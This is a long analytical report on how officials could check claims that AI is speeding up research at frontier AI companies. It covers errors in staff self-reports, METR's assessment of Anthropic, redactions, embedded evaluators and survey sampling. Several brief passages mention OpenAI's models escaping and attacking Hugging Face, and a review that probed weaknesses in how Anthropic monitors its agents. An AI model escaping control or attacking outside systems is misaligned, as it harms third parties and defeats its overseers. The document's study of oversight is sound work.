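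A fixed task is also less realistic. In 2025, Becker and colleagues avoided such tasks because, they argued, these tend to be self-contained and require little background knowledge. They cited an earlier experiment in which AI produced a 56% speed-up, but the developers only had to build a very basic web server. Speeding up a training script is much closer to the work of an AI company. But it still has a clear score, which makes it the sort of task where AI is strongest, and performance on it is weak evidence of how well a model helps somebody choose the next research project.

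The 1.8x figure comes from comparing what people achieved with each model, so it can't show whether they would have estimated their own speedup at 1.2x, 1.8x or 5x. Somebody who repeated the experiment could find out by asking each participant for an estimate before revealing the result.

### What carries over to company staff

No published study appears to have compared self-reports with an experiment inside a frontier AI company. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study of any group, its own 2025 trial, that had collected self-reports and experimental results from the same people using the same measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a different kind of check, METR's later review of Anthropic, which used staff surveys and about 15 interviews alongside company records.

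The 2025 trial includes a little evidence about people at these companies, because some of the 54 machine learning experts who predicted a 38% time saving came from frontier AI labs. They were judging other people's work, and METR combined their forecasts with those of academics, so the result doesn't show how well company staff judge their own work. But it gives no reason to think that working at a frontier company protects people from the mistake.

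The measured slowdown almost certainly does not carry over to AI company staff. Much of their work is writing short-lived code for new experiments, which resembles the small new projects where Becker and colleagues thought AI might already help. The tools have also improved a lot since that study. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Staff may also have access to better models than the public does.

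It is much less clear whether the error carries over. In November 2025, Hjalmar Wijk, who had given feedback on the 2025 trial, said publicly that he suspected the gains Anthropic staff reported for Opus 4.5 were inflated. The LessWrong user wunan quoted the remark because the figures seemed to show that AI was already making research two to three times as fast. Neither had an experiment that could settle the question.

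Correcting what staff say now for the 2025 error is difficult, partly because the two obvious ways to do it give very different answers. The developers believed that tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, when they took 119% as long. One could therefore multiply the time staff say tasks take with AI by about 1.5, or subtract 39 percentage points from the saving they report.

| What staff report | If the true time is 1.5 times what they believe | If they overestimate the saving by 39 points |
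|---|---|---|
| 2x as fast | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 3x as fast | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 4x as fast | 2.7x | 1.6x |

A report of 4x, the figure Anthropic published for Mythos Preview, could thus mean anything from a modest gain to a very large one, even if people's errors were the same size as in 2025. The size of the errors has probably changed since then. A large gain may be easier to notice than a small one, since it is hard to be mistaken about whether a week's work took a day. But the errors could also be larger now, because staff who have used AI agents every day for a year may only vaguely remember how long tasks used to take, and may run several agents at once or do work they would never have attempted by hand.

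Staff may also judge their own work correctly but miss the problems it causes for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. An engineer who tells an official that she is twice as productive may not know how much time a colleague now spends checking her code, so the official should interview the colleague too.

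For now, officials would do best to ask staff for facts that don't depend on imagining a world without AI. An engineer can say how long last week's evaluation took, whether she wrote any of the code herself, and how many times she had to correct the model. In the 2025 trial, developers' answers about how long their work took were good enough for METR to use as data.

An AI company could measure the error directly, and more easily than METR can. Before giving a new internal model to all its staff, it could give the model to a randomly chosen half and set everyone the same research task. Those with the new model would then estimate how much faster it had made them than the old one, which everyone had used until the week before. If they estimated a 3x speedup and the experiment showed 1.8x, the company would know roughly how far to discount similar estimates, at least for that kind of task.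 It would have to repeat the experiment with later models because the error might change with the tools. A government that receives staff estimates could ask the company for both the estimated and measured speedups.

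## An outside assessment that combined interviews with company records

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This was a high-access assessment, meaning that an outside assessor sees non-public company records and speaks to staff. METR could compare what people told it with benchmark scores, computing records and staffing figures, but it ran no experiment to test their answers.

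Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Chan and Huamani consider the findings significant because most information about AI and its risks comes from the companies themselves. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment but used free tokens (units of AI use) from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

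### What METR could see

Anthropic gave METR several kinds of evidence, and each could answer a different question:

| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for released and unreleased models | How fast the models were improving |
| The date each model became available to most staff | Where an unreleased model belongs on the timeline |
| Records of training compute | Whether faster growth in computing power explained the change |
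| Headcount and AI usage | Whether hiring or heavier use of AI might explain it |
| Staff polls | How much faster people felt they were working |
| About 15 interviews | What the internal figures meant, and what staff thought had caused the change |

According to METR's description in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic also shared its own analyses of the speedup from AI and its forecasts of a future model's performance. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests.

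*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on scores that Anthropic had recorded. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An official checking a claim such as "the model now designs most of my experiments" would want access to both the company's records and the model, because the records show what staff did with the model and a test shows what it can do without them.

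### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a checkable result. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. The result depends heavily on how one analyses it:

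| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing AECI | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4x |

At 1.9x, the company made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. An index like this has to place easy and hard tasks on a single scale, and if the hardest tasks are assumed to be further apart, recent models appear to have advanced more. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption produces the range from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

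If the period before October 2025 was unusually slow for Anthropic, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. Anthropic's newest models also get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic would not let it publish. Mowshowitz writes that the METR team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased its finding. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of staff uplift were also fairly low, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

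### What staff added

The interviews were most useful for explaining how AI could be speeding up research. One researcher, whom Brinsa cites, said that some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of work. With AI, people now try far more ideas. A record of computing use could show that the number of experiments had risen, but it would not show which experiments people had wanted to run but given up on.

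Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup, which conflicts with METR's conclusion that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration. Both views could be right if the researcher was thinking of late 2025, when METR believes other factors mattered more. The researcher might also have noticed new colleagues more readily than gradual improvements in tools. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI, so an official who had interviewed only one of these two people would have gotten a misleadingly clear answer.

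METR also looked at informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji reactions. In October, respondents said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A similar poll in April produced the 4x figure for Mythos Preview. Taken at face value, these results imply that staff became three times as productive in six months, though the polls may have used different wording, respondents and averages.

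A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be correct, because faster staff still wait for computing power and try ideas that fail. Under Anthropic's earlier estimate that 40x productivity would double the pace of progress, 12x would raise it by a factor of about 1.6. Under Greenblatt's estimate that 5.3x is enough, 12x would raise it by a factor of about 2.8. METR's twofold answer lies between the two, but this is weak confirmation, since any poll result between 5.3x and 40x would have produced a range that includes a doubling. The poll also compared working with AI to working without it, while METR compared Anthropic's current pace with a period when staff were already using AI.

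METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. In interviews, however, researchers described "signs of life", early indications that such contributions might come soon. Benchmark scores would be a poor measure of this, because AI might be close to taking over one part of training and far from taking over another. A government that heard this remark would have reason to ask which part of training the researchers meant, and to ask again a month later.

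### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guessed that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It did not calculate this figure from a formula. Its published reasoning works mostly by ruling out or limiting other explanations:

1. METR asked whether the change was lasting. A single breakthrough would raise the capabilities of the next model, but progress should then return to its old pace. The scores of newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.
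2. It considered computing power. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain an acceleration only by growing faster than before. METR was confident that this was not the cause.
3. It considered other causes unrelated to AI and judged that they had probably played a large role in late 2025. This fits what Anthropic's researchers had said about the advances behind Mythos Preview, which they attributed mainly to people.
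4. It judged how much of the remaining acceleration came from AI, using the interviews and evidence that Anthropic later redacted. By October 2026, METR thought, AI was the main cause.

The last step, attributing the acceleration to AI, is the least certain, and METR acknowledged substantial uncertainty about it. Ruling out computing power does not show that AI was responsible, because better management, more researchers or a good choice of research direction could also have a lasting effect. METR also gave no separate figures for each stage of training, so readers can't check whether the acceleration was greatest where staff use AI most.

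The 80% is a share of the increase in Anthropic's research progress, though it is also easy to misread as a share of all the company's research. If progress now runs at twice the old pace, the increase equals the old pace, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. Without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. AI has added only 0.24 times the old pace if the true overall figure is 1.3x, and 1.6 times if it is 3x. An official preparing for faster AI progress should plan for that range and ask whether AI's share of the increase is rising.

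Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding may matter more to a government than the 80% figure, since it concerns what happens next. But it is much harder to check because Anthropic redacted the details.

### Why Epoch saw no speedup

According to IFP, Epoch AI's own benchmarking showed no recent speedup in AI capabilities as of August 2026. METR used a version of the same index and found that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled. There are several ways both could be right.

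The simplest explanation for the difference is that Epoch measured AI progress in general, while METR studied one company. If Anthropic started behind its rivals and then caught up, its own trend would become steeper even if the best models in the industry improved no faster than before. METR's 1.4x result, which includes other developers' models, is much closer to Epoch's than its 1.9x result is. METR offers two explanations for the gap between its own figures. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later increase, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

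Another possible reason is access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the same rate. He adds that including the recent internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7x to about 1.9x. Much of the acceleration was already visible in the models Anthropic had released or described, but most of the evidence that it was continuing came from inside the company.

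Epoch's finding was also two to three months older than METR's. Few new models came out in that time, so one or two strong scores can noticeably change a trend. The disagreement is therefore a reason to ask Anthropic's researchers about the slow period before October 2025, since they might know of a failed training run or a change in how the company tested its models. It is not by itself a reason to reject METR's estimate.

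### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence it found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in methods that get more out of the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

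Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them because the information was commercially sensitive. This concern is reasonable and arguably also relates to safety, since a paper explaining how to double the pace of AI research would presumably help everyone do so. But METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

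The *Frontier Risk Report* shows that redactions on this scale are not inevitable. In it, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But that report examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The acceleration of research is closer to the companies' trade secrets, so governments should expect less to be published about it.

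Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. An official with full access would still need to hear the people who produced the figures argue about how to interpret them.

Anthropic's August risk report shows what a government misses by reading only the public version. In the public text, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration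 of 1.97x.

The public sentence was defensible, but it made Anthropic seem further from its capability threshold than it was. The threshold gives a doubling of the pace of progress as an example of a dramatic acceleration, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the company's policy and her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's own view was only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed it. An official who relied on the public risk report would have learned about three months late how close the company was. At twice the old pace, the company makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in six.

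There is no public sign that any government has read the unredacted assessment or the private risk report. Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain the full assessment and endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that it subpoena Anthropic. A congressional committee already has the power to do this. It could also read the material in private, which would address most of Anthropic's objection, since the company says it fears that other developers would learn from the material.

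Anthropic also limited the assessment by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. It did this midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that METR recognised that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A government that relied on METR's reports would face both problems, because the company can decide what METR studies and whether to let it return.

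### Whom assessors may question

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes more settled terms for such work. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a company's systems, staff and documents that is similar to an employee's, usually while working in its offices. The paper appeared in September, before METR published its findings, and draws on two smaller exercises. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how Anthropic monitors its AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated the escape of OpenAI's models.

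The OpenAI investigation shows why access to people matters as well as access to data. OpenAI had planned to host the evaluators for two days, but they spent six on site because they needed to ask how the company had assembled the datasets they were analysing and to deal with gaps in the first material they received.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators interview the staff who build and run safety systems, send them questionnaires, watch demonstrations, attend important meetings and read internal messaging channels. Staff often know things that nobody has written down, and evaluators can compare their accounts with the company's official one. If a company refuses a request for additional access, it should give a specific reason.

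These terms would not automatically cover AI R&D automation. The paper's minimum scope is agent monitoring, security controls on agents, and model alignment, and evaluators could assess all three without asking anyone how much AI had sped up research. However, one proposed interview would come close to the subject, because evaluators would ask alignment researchers whether current techniques will still work in three, six and twelve months and, if not, whether replacements will be ready. A researcher who expects a technique to fail within six months must have some idea of how fast the models are improving, so an evaluator could ask about that next.

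An evaluator may hear less if a manager sits in on the interview. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies supervise evaluators, escort them and have lawyers review their notes. Supervision does little harm when an evaluator is using a computer, but in an interview the supervisor would hear who had complained about the safety team's budget, and a lawyer reviewing the notes would read it. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. They also expect people to reveal more in informal conversation, including concerns they have not raised with management. A company could reconcile secrecy with candour by using an escort from outside the interviewee's part of the organisation, removing the speaker's name from the notes, and having lawyers review them only for technical secrets.

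### What evaluators disclose and when they escalate

A company could let evaluators disclose nothing, confirm only that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The company would see each report first and could redact only sensitive information, not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and the right to say whether any redaction affects the conclusions. METR already had that right at Anthropic, but the limit on redaction would have changed its report if the two sides could have agreed on which evidence was truly sensitive.

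The paper also discusses clauses that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company withdraw when the findings were worst. Staff should also know that confidential notes may not remain confidential. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Similarly, an employee's criticism of an AI company's safeguards in an interview might later appear in a lawsuit.

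When an evaluator hears something alarming, the paper's proposed route starts inside the company:

1. A senior employee responsible for safety reviews the findings and oversees the response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. As embedded assessments mature, particularly serious or unresolved concerns go to a government body if the other mechanisms have failed.

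This gives the company a chance to fix the problem quickly, but the government finds out last. The first step could also be awkward, because at Anthropic the senior employee might well be the responsible scaling officer, who helps decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A researcher who disagreed with that decision would be appealing to one of the people who made it. For a few kinds of news, such as a sudden jump in how much research a model does by itself, it would make more sense to tell the board and the government on the same day.

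The paper recommends continuous assessments. A team that visits on a fixed schedule can miss what happens between visits, and the company can prepare its documents and staff for each one. A permanent team could hear about a new internal model the week staff start using it. The paper suggests keeping such a team independent by having colleagues from outside the company periodically review its findings.

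### Companies' promises and a government presence

Several company leaders have endorsed the idea of embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to them and promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessment teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed only general support. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* cites a Reuters report from October that Anthropic had granted METR employee-level access to its models.

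None of these promises gives a government access. They also remain voluntary, so a company could narrow the terms after an embarrassing report.

IFP proposes that Congress empower CAISI to "forward deploy its staff" into frontier AI companies, so that the government would know more about their major research projects, internal deployments and approach to managing risk. These staff would be similar to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They could read what a company redacts from public reports and interview the researchers who produced it. IFP also recommends a direct line to a senior official, which would let them pass on a warning without waiting for the company's board.

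Assessments like METR's would take few people by the standards of a regulator. If CAISI kept a team the size of METR's at each of five companies all year, it would need about 12 or 13 staff, or 7% of the 184 that IFP recommends. They would have to be unusually skilled, though, since METR's experienced researchers remained unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

The proposal would also give CAISI a conflict of interest. IFP wants it to be able to sign contracts with the same companies, for example to subsidise computing power for their alignment teams. A researcher might speak more freely to an agency that was paying for her experiments, or might avoid telling it that they were going badly. CAISI could separate the two roles by not letting the people who manage a company's contracts interview its staff.

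Outside evaluators would still be needed alongside government staff, because officials might keep what they learn secret or face political pressure over it. METR could keep publishing its conclusions while CAISI staff read the redacted evidence and told Congress whether it supported those conclusions. For Anthropic, CAISI staff could first use the headcount figures that the public can't see to examine the disagreement between the researcher who credited hiring and the METR team that credited AI.

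## Who answers, and how candidly

METR spoke to about 15 people at Anthropic, which employs several thousand. Those interviews can't show whether the researcher who credited hiring for the speedup was alone in that view or shared it with hundreds of colleagues. Finding out depends on who agrees to talk and how frank they are, so better questions wouldn't be enough.

### The 157 who did not take part

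Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, of whom 20 put automated AI research among the gravest risks from AI. That is 80% of those who talked, but the views of the other 157 could put the share among everyone invited almost anywhere:

- If all 157 disagreed, the share is 20/182, or 11%.
- If all 157 agreed, it is 177/182, or 97%.

Neither extreme is likely, but the 86-point gap between them equals the percentage of people who did not answer. Without further assumptions, only more answers can narrow it. At a 90% response rate, the gap would be 10 points.

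How misleading the 80% figure is depends on why people didn't take part. An engineer whose employer forbids outside interviews will decline whether or not she is worried, so her absence need not distort the result. A researcher who finds talk of an intelligence explosion silly will probably ignore the invitation, and his absence pushes the figure up.

In government interviews, the bias could go the other way. The most worried employees may be the most afraid that a colleague will see them with an official. The agency would then hear mainly from contented staff, and might not know which way to correct for the bias.

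### None out of sixteen

After its follow-up conversations about Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff it had surveyed believed the model met the threshold. Even if all 16 had clearly said no and Anthropic had picked them at random, a sizeable minority of their colleagues could have disagreed. If 17% of all technical staff (340 people in a staff of 2,000) thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in 20 (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05).

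The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| People asked, all of whom say no | Highest true share still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The rows for seven and 18 people correspond to Anthropic's unanimous surveys about Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The first answers about Opus 4.6 are even less precise. Five of the 16 were positive, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 11% to 59%.

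All these figures assume a random sample, and company samples of heavy users are far from random. People use a tool heavily because it suits their work, and they get more out of it with practice, so their productivity estimates will tend to exceed the company average. On the replacement question, the bias could go either way, since heavy users also know the model's failures best. Asking 300 of them would give a precise answer about heavy users but wouldn't show how the rest of the company would answer.

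### Pressures on the answers

People who do answer may still shade what they say, and the same pressure can affect a question about what AI can do differently from one about how dangerous it is. The incentives suggest these directions:

| Pressure | Reports of what AI can do | Reports of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | Too high, because capable models raise the share price | Usually too low, because bad news may lower the price or bring restrictions |
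| Belief in the company's mission | Too high | Too high for AI in general, too low for the person's own employer |
| Pride in the tools | Too high | Too low for the tools' faults |
| Fear of retaliation | Too low, if the company wants to keep an ability quiet | Too low |
| Wish for regulation | Too high | Too high |
| Restricted knowledge | Too low for secret projects, otherwise unclear | Unclear |

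Some critics would dispute the first row. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports their claim that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as the dominant companies. On that view, staff who own shares have a reason to overstate the danger.

Money is unlikely to be the whole explanation for AI company staff's warnings about AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left after four months, two months before he would have been entitled to any Anthropic shares. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", yet his warning was at least as stark as those of colleagues who stayed. His case is only partial evidence, because he is one person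 and still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

One of those colleagues, Samuel Marks, leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems too capable for people to check directly. He wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Senior staff usually know more, but they also tend to own more shares, so Marks's observation fits both the critics' account and the employees' own.

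An official could learn more by asking for facts that would embarrass the company. Someone who wants to raise the share price has a motive to describe the next model as frighteningly capable, but none to admit that his team skipped a safety test. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about where the pressure to race would lead. This answer is less dramatic than his resignation post but more useful to an official, because it separates what he had seen from what he feared.

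Belief in the mission can make people frank about AI and lenient towards their employer. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Coxon's argument that researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they think a competitor would go faster if they stopped. People who reason this way need to believe that their own company is more careful than its rivals. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction above 10% within a decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he believed it was trying its best. He may well be right, but officials should be wary when staff compare their own company's caution with a rival's.

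People make honest mistakes about their own productivity, and pride adds to these errors because the staff who rate a model often built it.

Fear mostly keeps people quiet. In 2024, Fortune reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Even if the company had good grounds, other staff may wonder whether a frank conversation with an official would count as mishandling. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press but express fear in private, so an official who hasn't earned their trust will probably hear the softened account.

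Even candid staff can mislead an official when they lack direct knowledge of a model. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased one and restricted research access to it. Most of the company's researchers could presumably describe that model only from hearsay. Interviewers should therefore ask which models each person has used and treat "I don't know" as a good answer. If, for example, two of the 12 people with access to a new model report that it designs its own experiments, their reports matter more than what a thousand colleagues without access believe.

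### Anonymity in a team of ten

Survey researchers have long asked about drug use, cheating and other things people prefer to hide. Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan reviewed this work in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (2007) and found that people admit more on a form they fill in themselves than to an interviewer. Interviews are better for follow-up questions, so an official could use both, ending each interview by giving the employee a short form to complete alone and return to someone else.

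But leaving out names does little to protect people on a small team. If an agency reports that all ten members of a team distrust the plan for containing the next model, their manager learns what each of them thinks. If it reports that only one does, the manager can probably guess who it is from past arguments in meetings. Breaking the answers down by seniority or length of service makes guessing easier. The most valuable answers are often the easiest to trace, because they contain details that few people know. Perhaps only three people could know, for example, that a reviewer approved 300 changes last Tuesday without opening them.

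Field and colleagues protected their participants by replacing names, describing employers only in general terms, and letting participants skip questions and check their quotations before publication. As a result, readers know that seven participants were research scientists at frontier companies, but not which companies. Academic readers can do without the companies' names, but an official who hears that a company's monitoring is failing needs to know which company it is.

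An agency can withhold results for any group below a certain size, say ten people. But some of the teams it most needs to hear from, such as those that test for dangerous capabilities, may be about that small.

Another method, randomised response, protects people even if somebody sees their form. Stanley Warner proposed the idea in 1965. In one common version, each person secretly rolls a die. On a one they tick "yes" and on a six they tick "no", whatever the truth, and on any other number they answer honestly. Nobody can then hold a "yes" against an individual, but the analyst can still work out the overall share:

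share ticking "yes" = 1/6 + 2/3 × true share

If 35% of 300 employees tick "yes", the true share is about 27.5%. The method needs roughly two and a half times as many respondents as a direct question for the same precision, so it could work across a whole company but not in a team of ten.

Employees asked for this kind of protection in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which calls on companies to provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach their boards, regulators and an independent organisation. Six of the 13 signers withheld their names, according to The Hill.

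### What 1,300 signatures show

The much larger letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to back international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Signing it carried less personal risk, but 267 of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day still withheld their names, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). Anthropic's chief executive signed by name. Willison gives a total of 1,324 signatories a few days later.

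At least 1,300 people at competing companies supported this request, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so the concern extends beyond a few unhappy safety researchers. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that such agreement was striking in an industry with so many bitter rivalries.

But the count gives no share of opinion, because a letter offers no way to answer "no". Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared early signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

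| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who had signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The other 96% include people who disagreed, were too nervous or too busy to sign, never sign anything, or hadn't yet heard of the letter. True support could be anywhere from 4% to nearly 100%. Anthropic's signing rate was five times Google's, but this may be because the letter circulated more widely at a company whose chief executive had signed it, rather than because Anthropic's staff were more worried. The signatories also include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, who are unlikely to have seen an unreleased model design an experiment.

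Signers also meant different things by signing. In comments left with their signatures, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and called for it to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down if it became dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, and signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. A survey would have put these three in different categories.

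The organisers had good reason to allow such variety. Mowshowitz praises the letter's wording for saying about as much as it could without losing signatures. As a result, its main factual claim concerns what "the world's leading AI companies believe" about automating research, so employees could sign without vouching for anything they had seen themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees risk little by signing something their employer supports. This probably raised the number of signatures, and it makes them weaker evidence of independent concern.

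Critics have attacked the letter from opposite sides. The AI Daily Brief lists accusations of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, and the complaint that companies were asking the US government to stop work they could stop themselves. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, thought the letter was far too soft, complaining that "emerging risks" could mean either a model that hacks another company or the end of humanity. He assumed that communications teams had fought over the wording.

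The signers argue that a company that slows down alone falls behind, which weakens the complaint that companies could stop by themselves. Regulatory capture is a fair worry about executives, whose companies might gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, but it doesn't explain why a software engineer would sign. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed while declaring himself firmly opposed to regulatory capture. Soares is right that the text is ambiguous, and an official can't tell from the signatures how many signers held the stronger view.

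IFP concludes that open letters and companies' private studies are not enough to evaluate the letter's claims properly. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote in a comment that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked Claude for suggestions, but now he writes none, gives high-level instructions and lets Claude run the experiments. An agency could ask a random sample of staff whether their work has changed in the same way, and then whether they would support a slowdown now, later or never.

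### When worried staff leave

Coxon signed the letter and had left the industry six weeks later. A month after that, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

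If many follow his advice, later surveys may show less worry although nothing has become safer. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 30 are seriously worried. Over a year, 15 of the worried and five of the others leave. The company hires 20 replacements, two of whom are worried. The share of worried staff has fallen from 30% to 17%, but nobody has changed their mind and the models may have become more dangerous.

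There are signs of such a pattern at OpenAI, though not proof. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several departures from the company's safety and alignment work, including the heads of safety systems and ethics. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* reports that the leader of Anthropic's safeguards research team left in early 2026 with a letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. But people also leave for better offers or because they are tired, and Hubinger and Marks, who are as worried as almost anyone, stayed. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, Anthropic's most senior staff are still concerned despite the departures.

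Fast growth has a similar effect. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-tenured employees, according to Bot Mutiny. A second survey of such a company, a year or two after the first, would reach many new people, so a change in the average answer might reflect who had been hired more than what staff had experienced.

### Better samples and their costs

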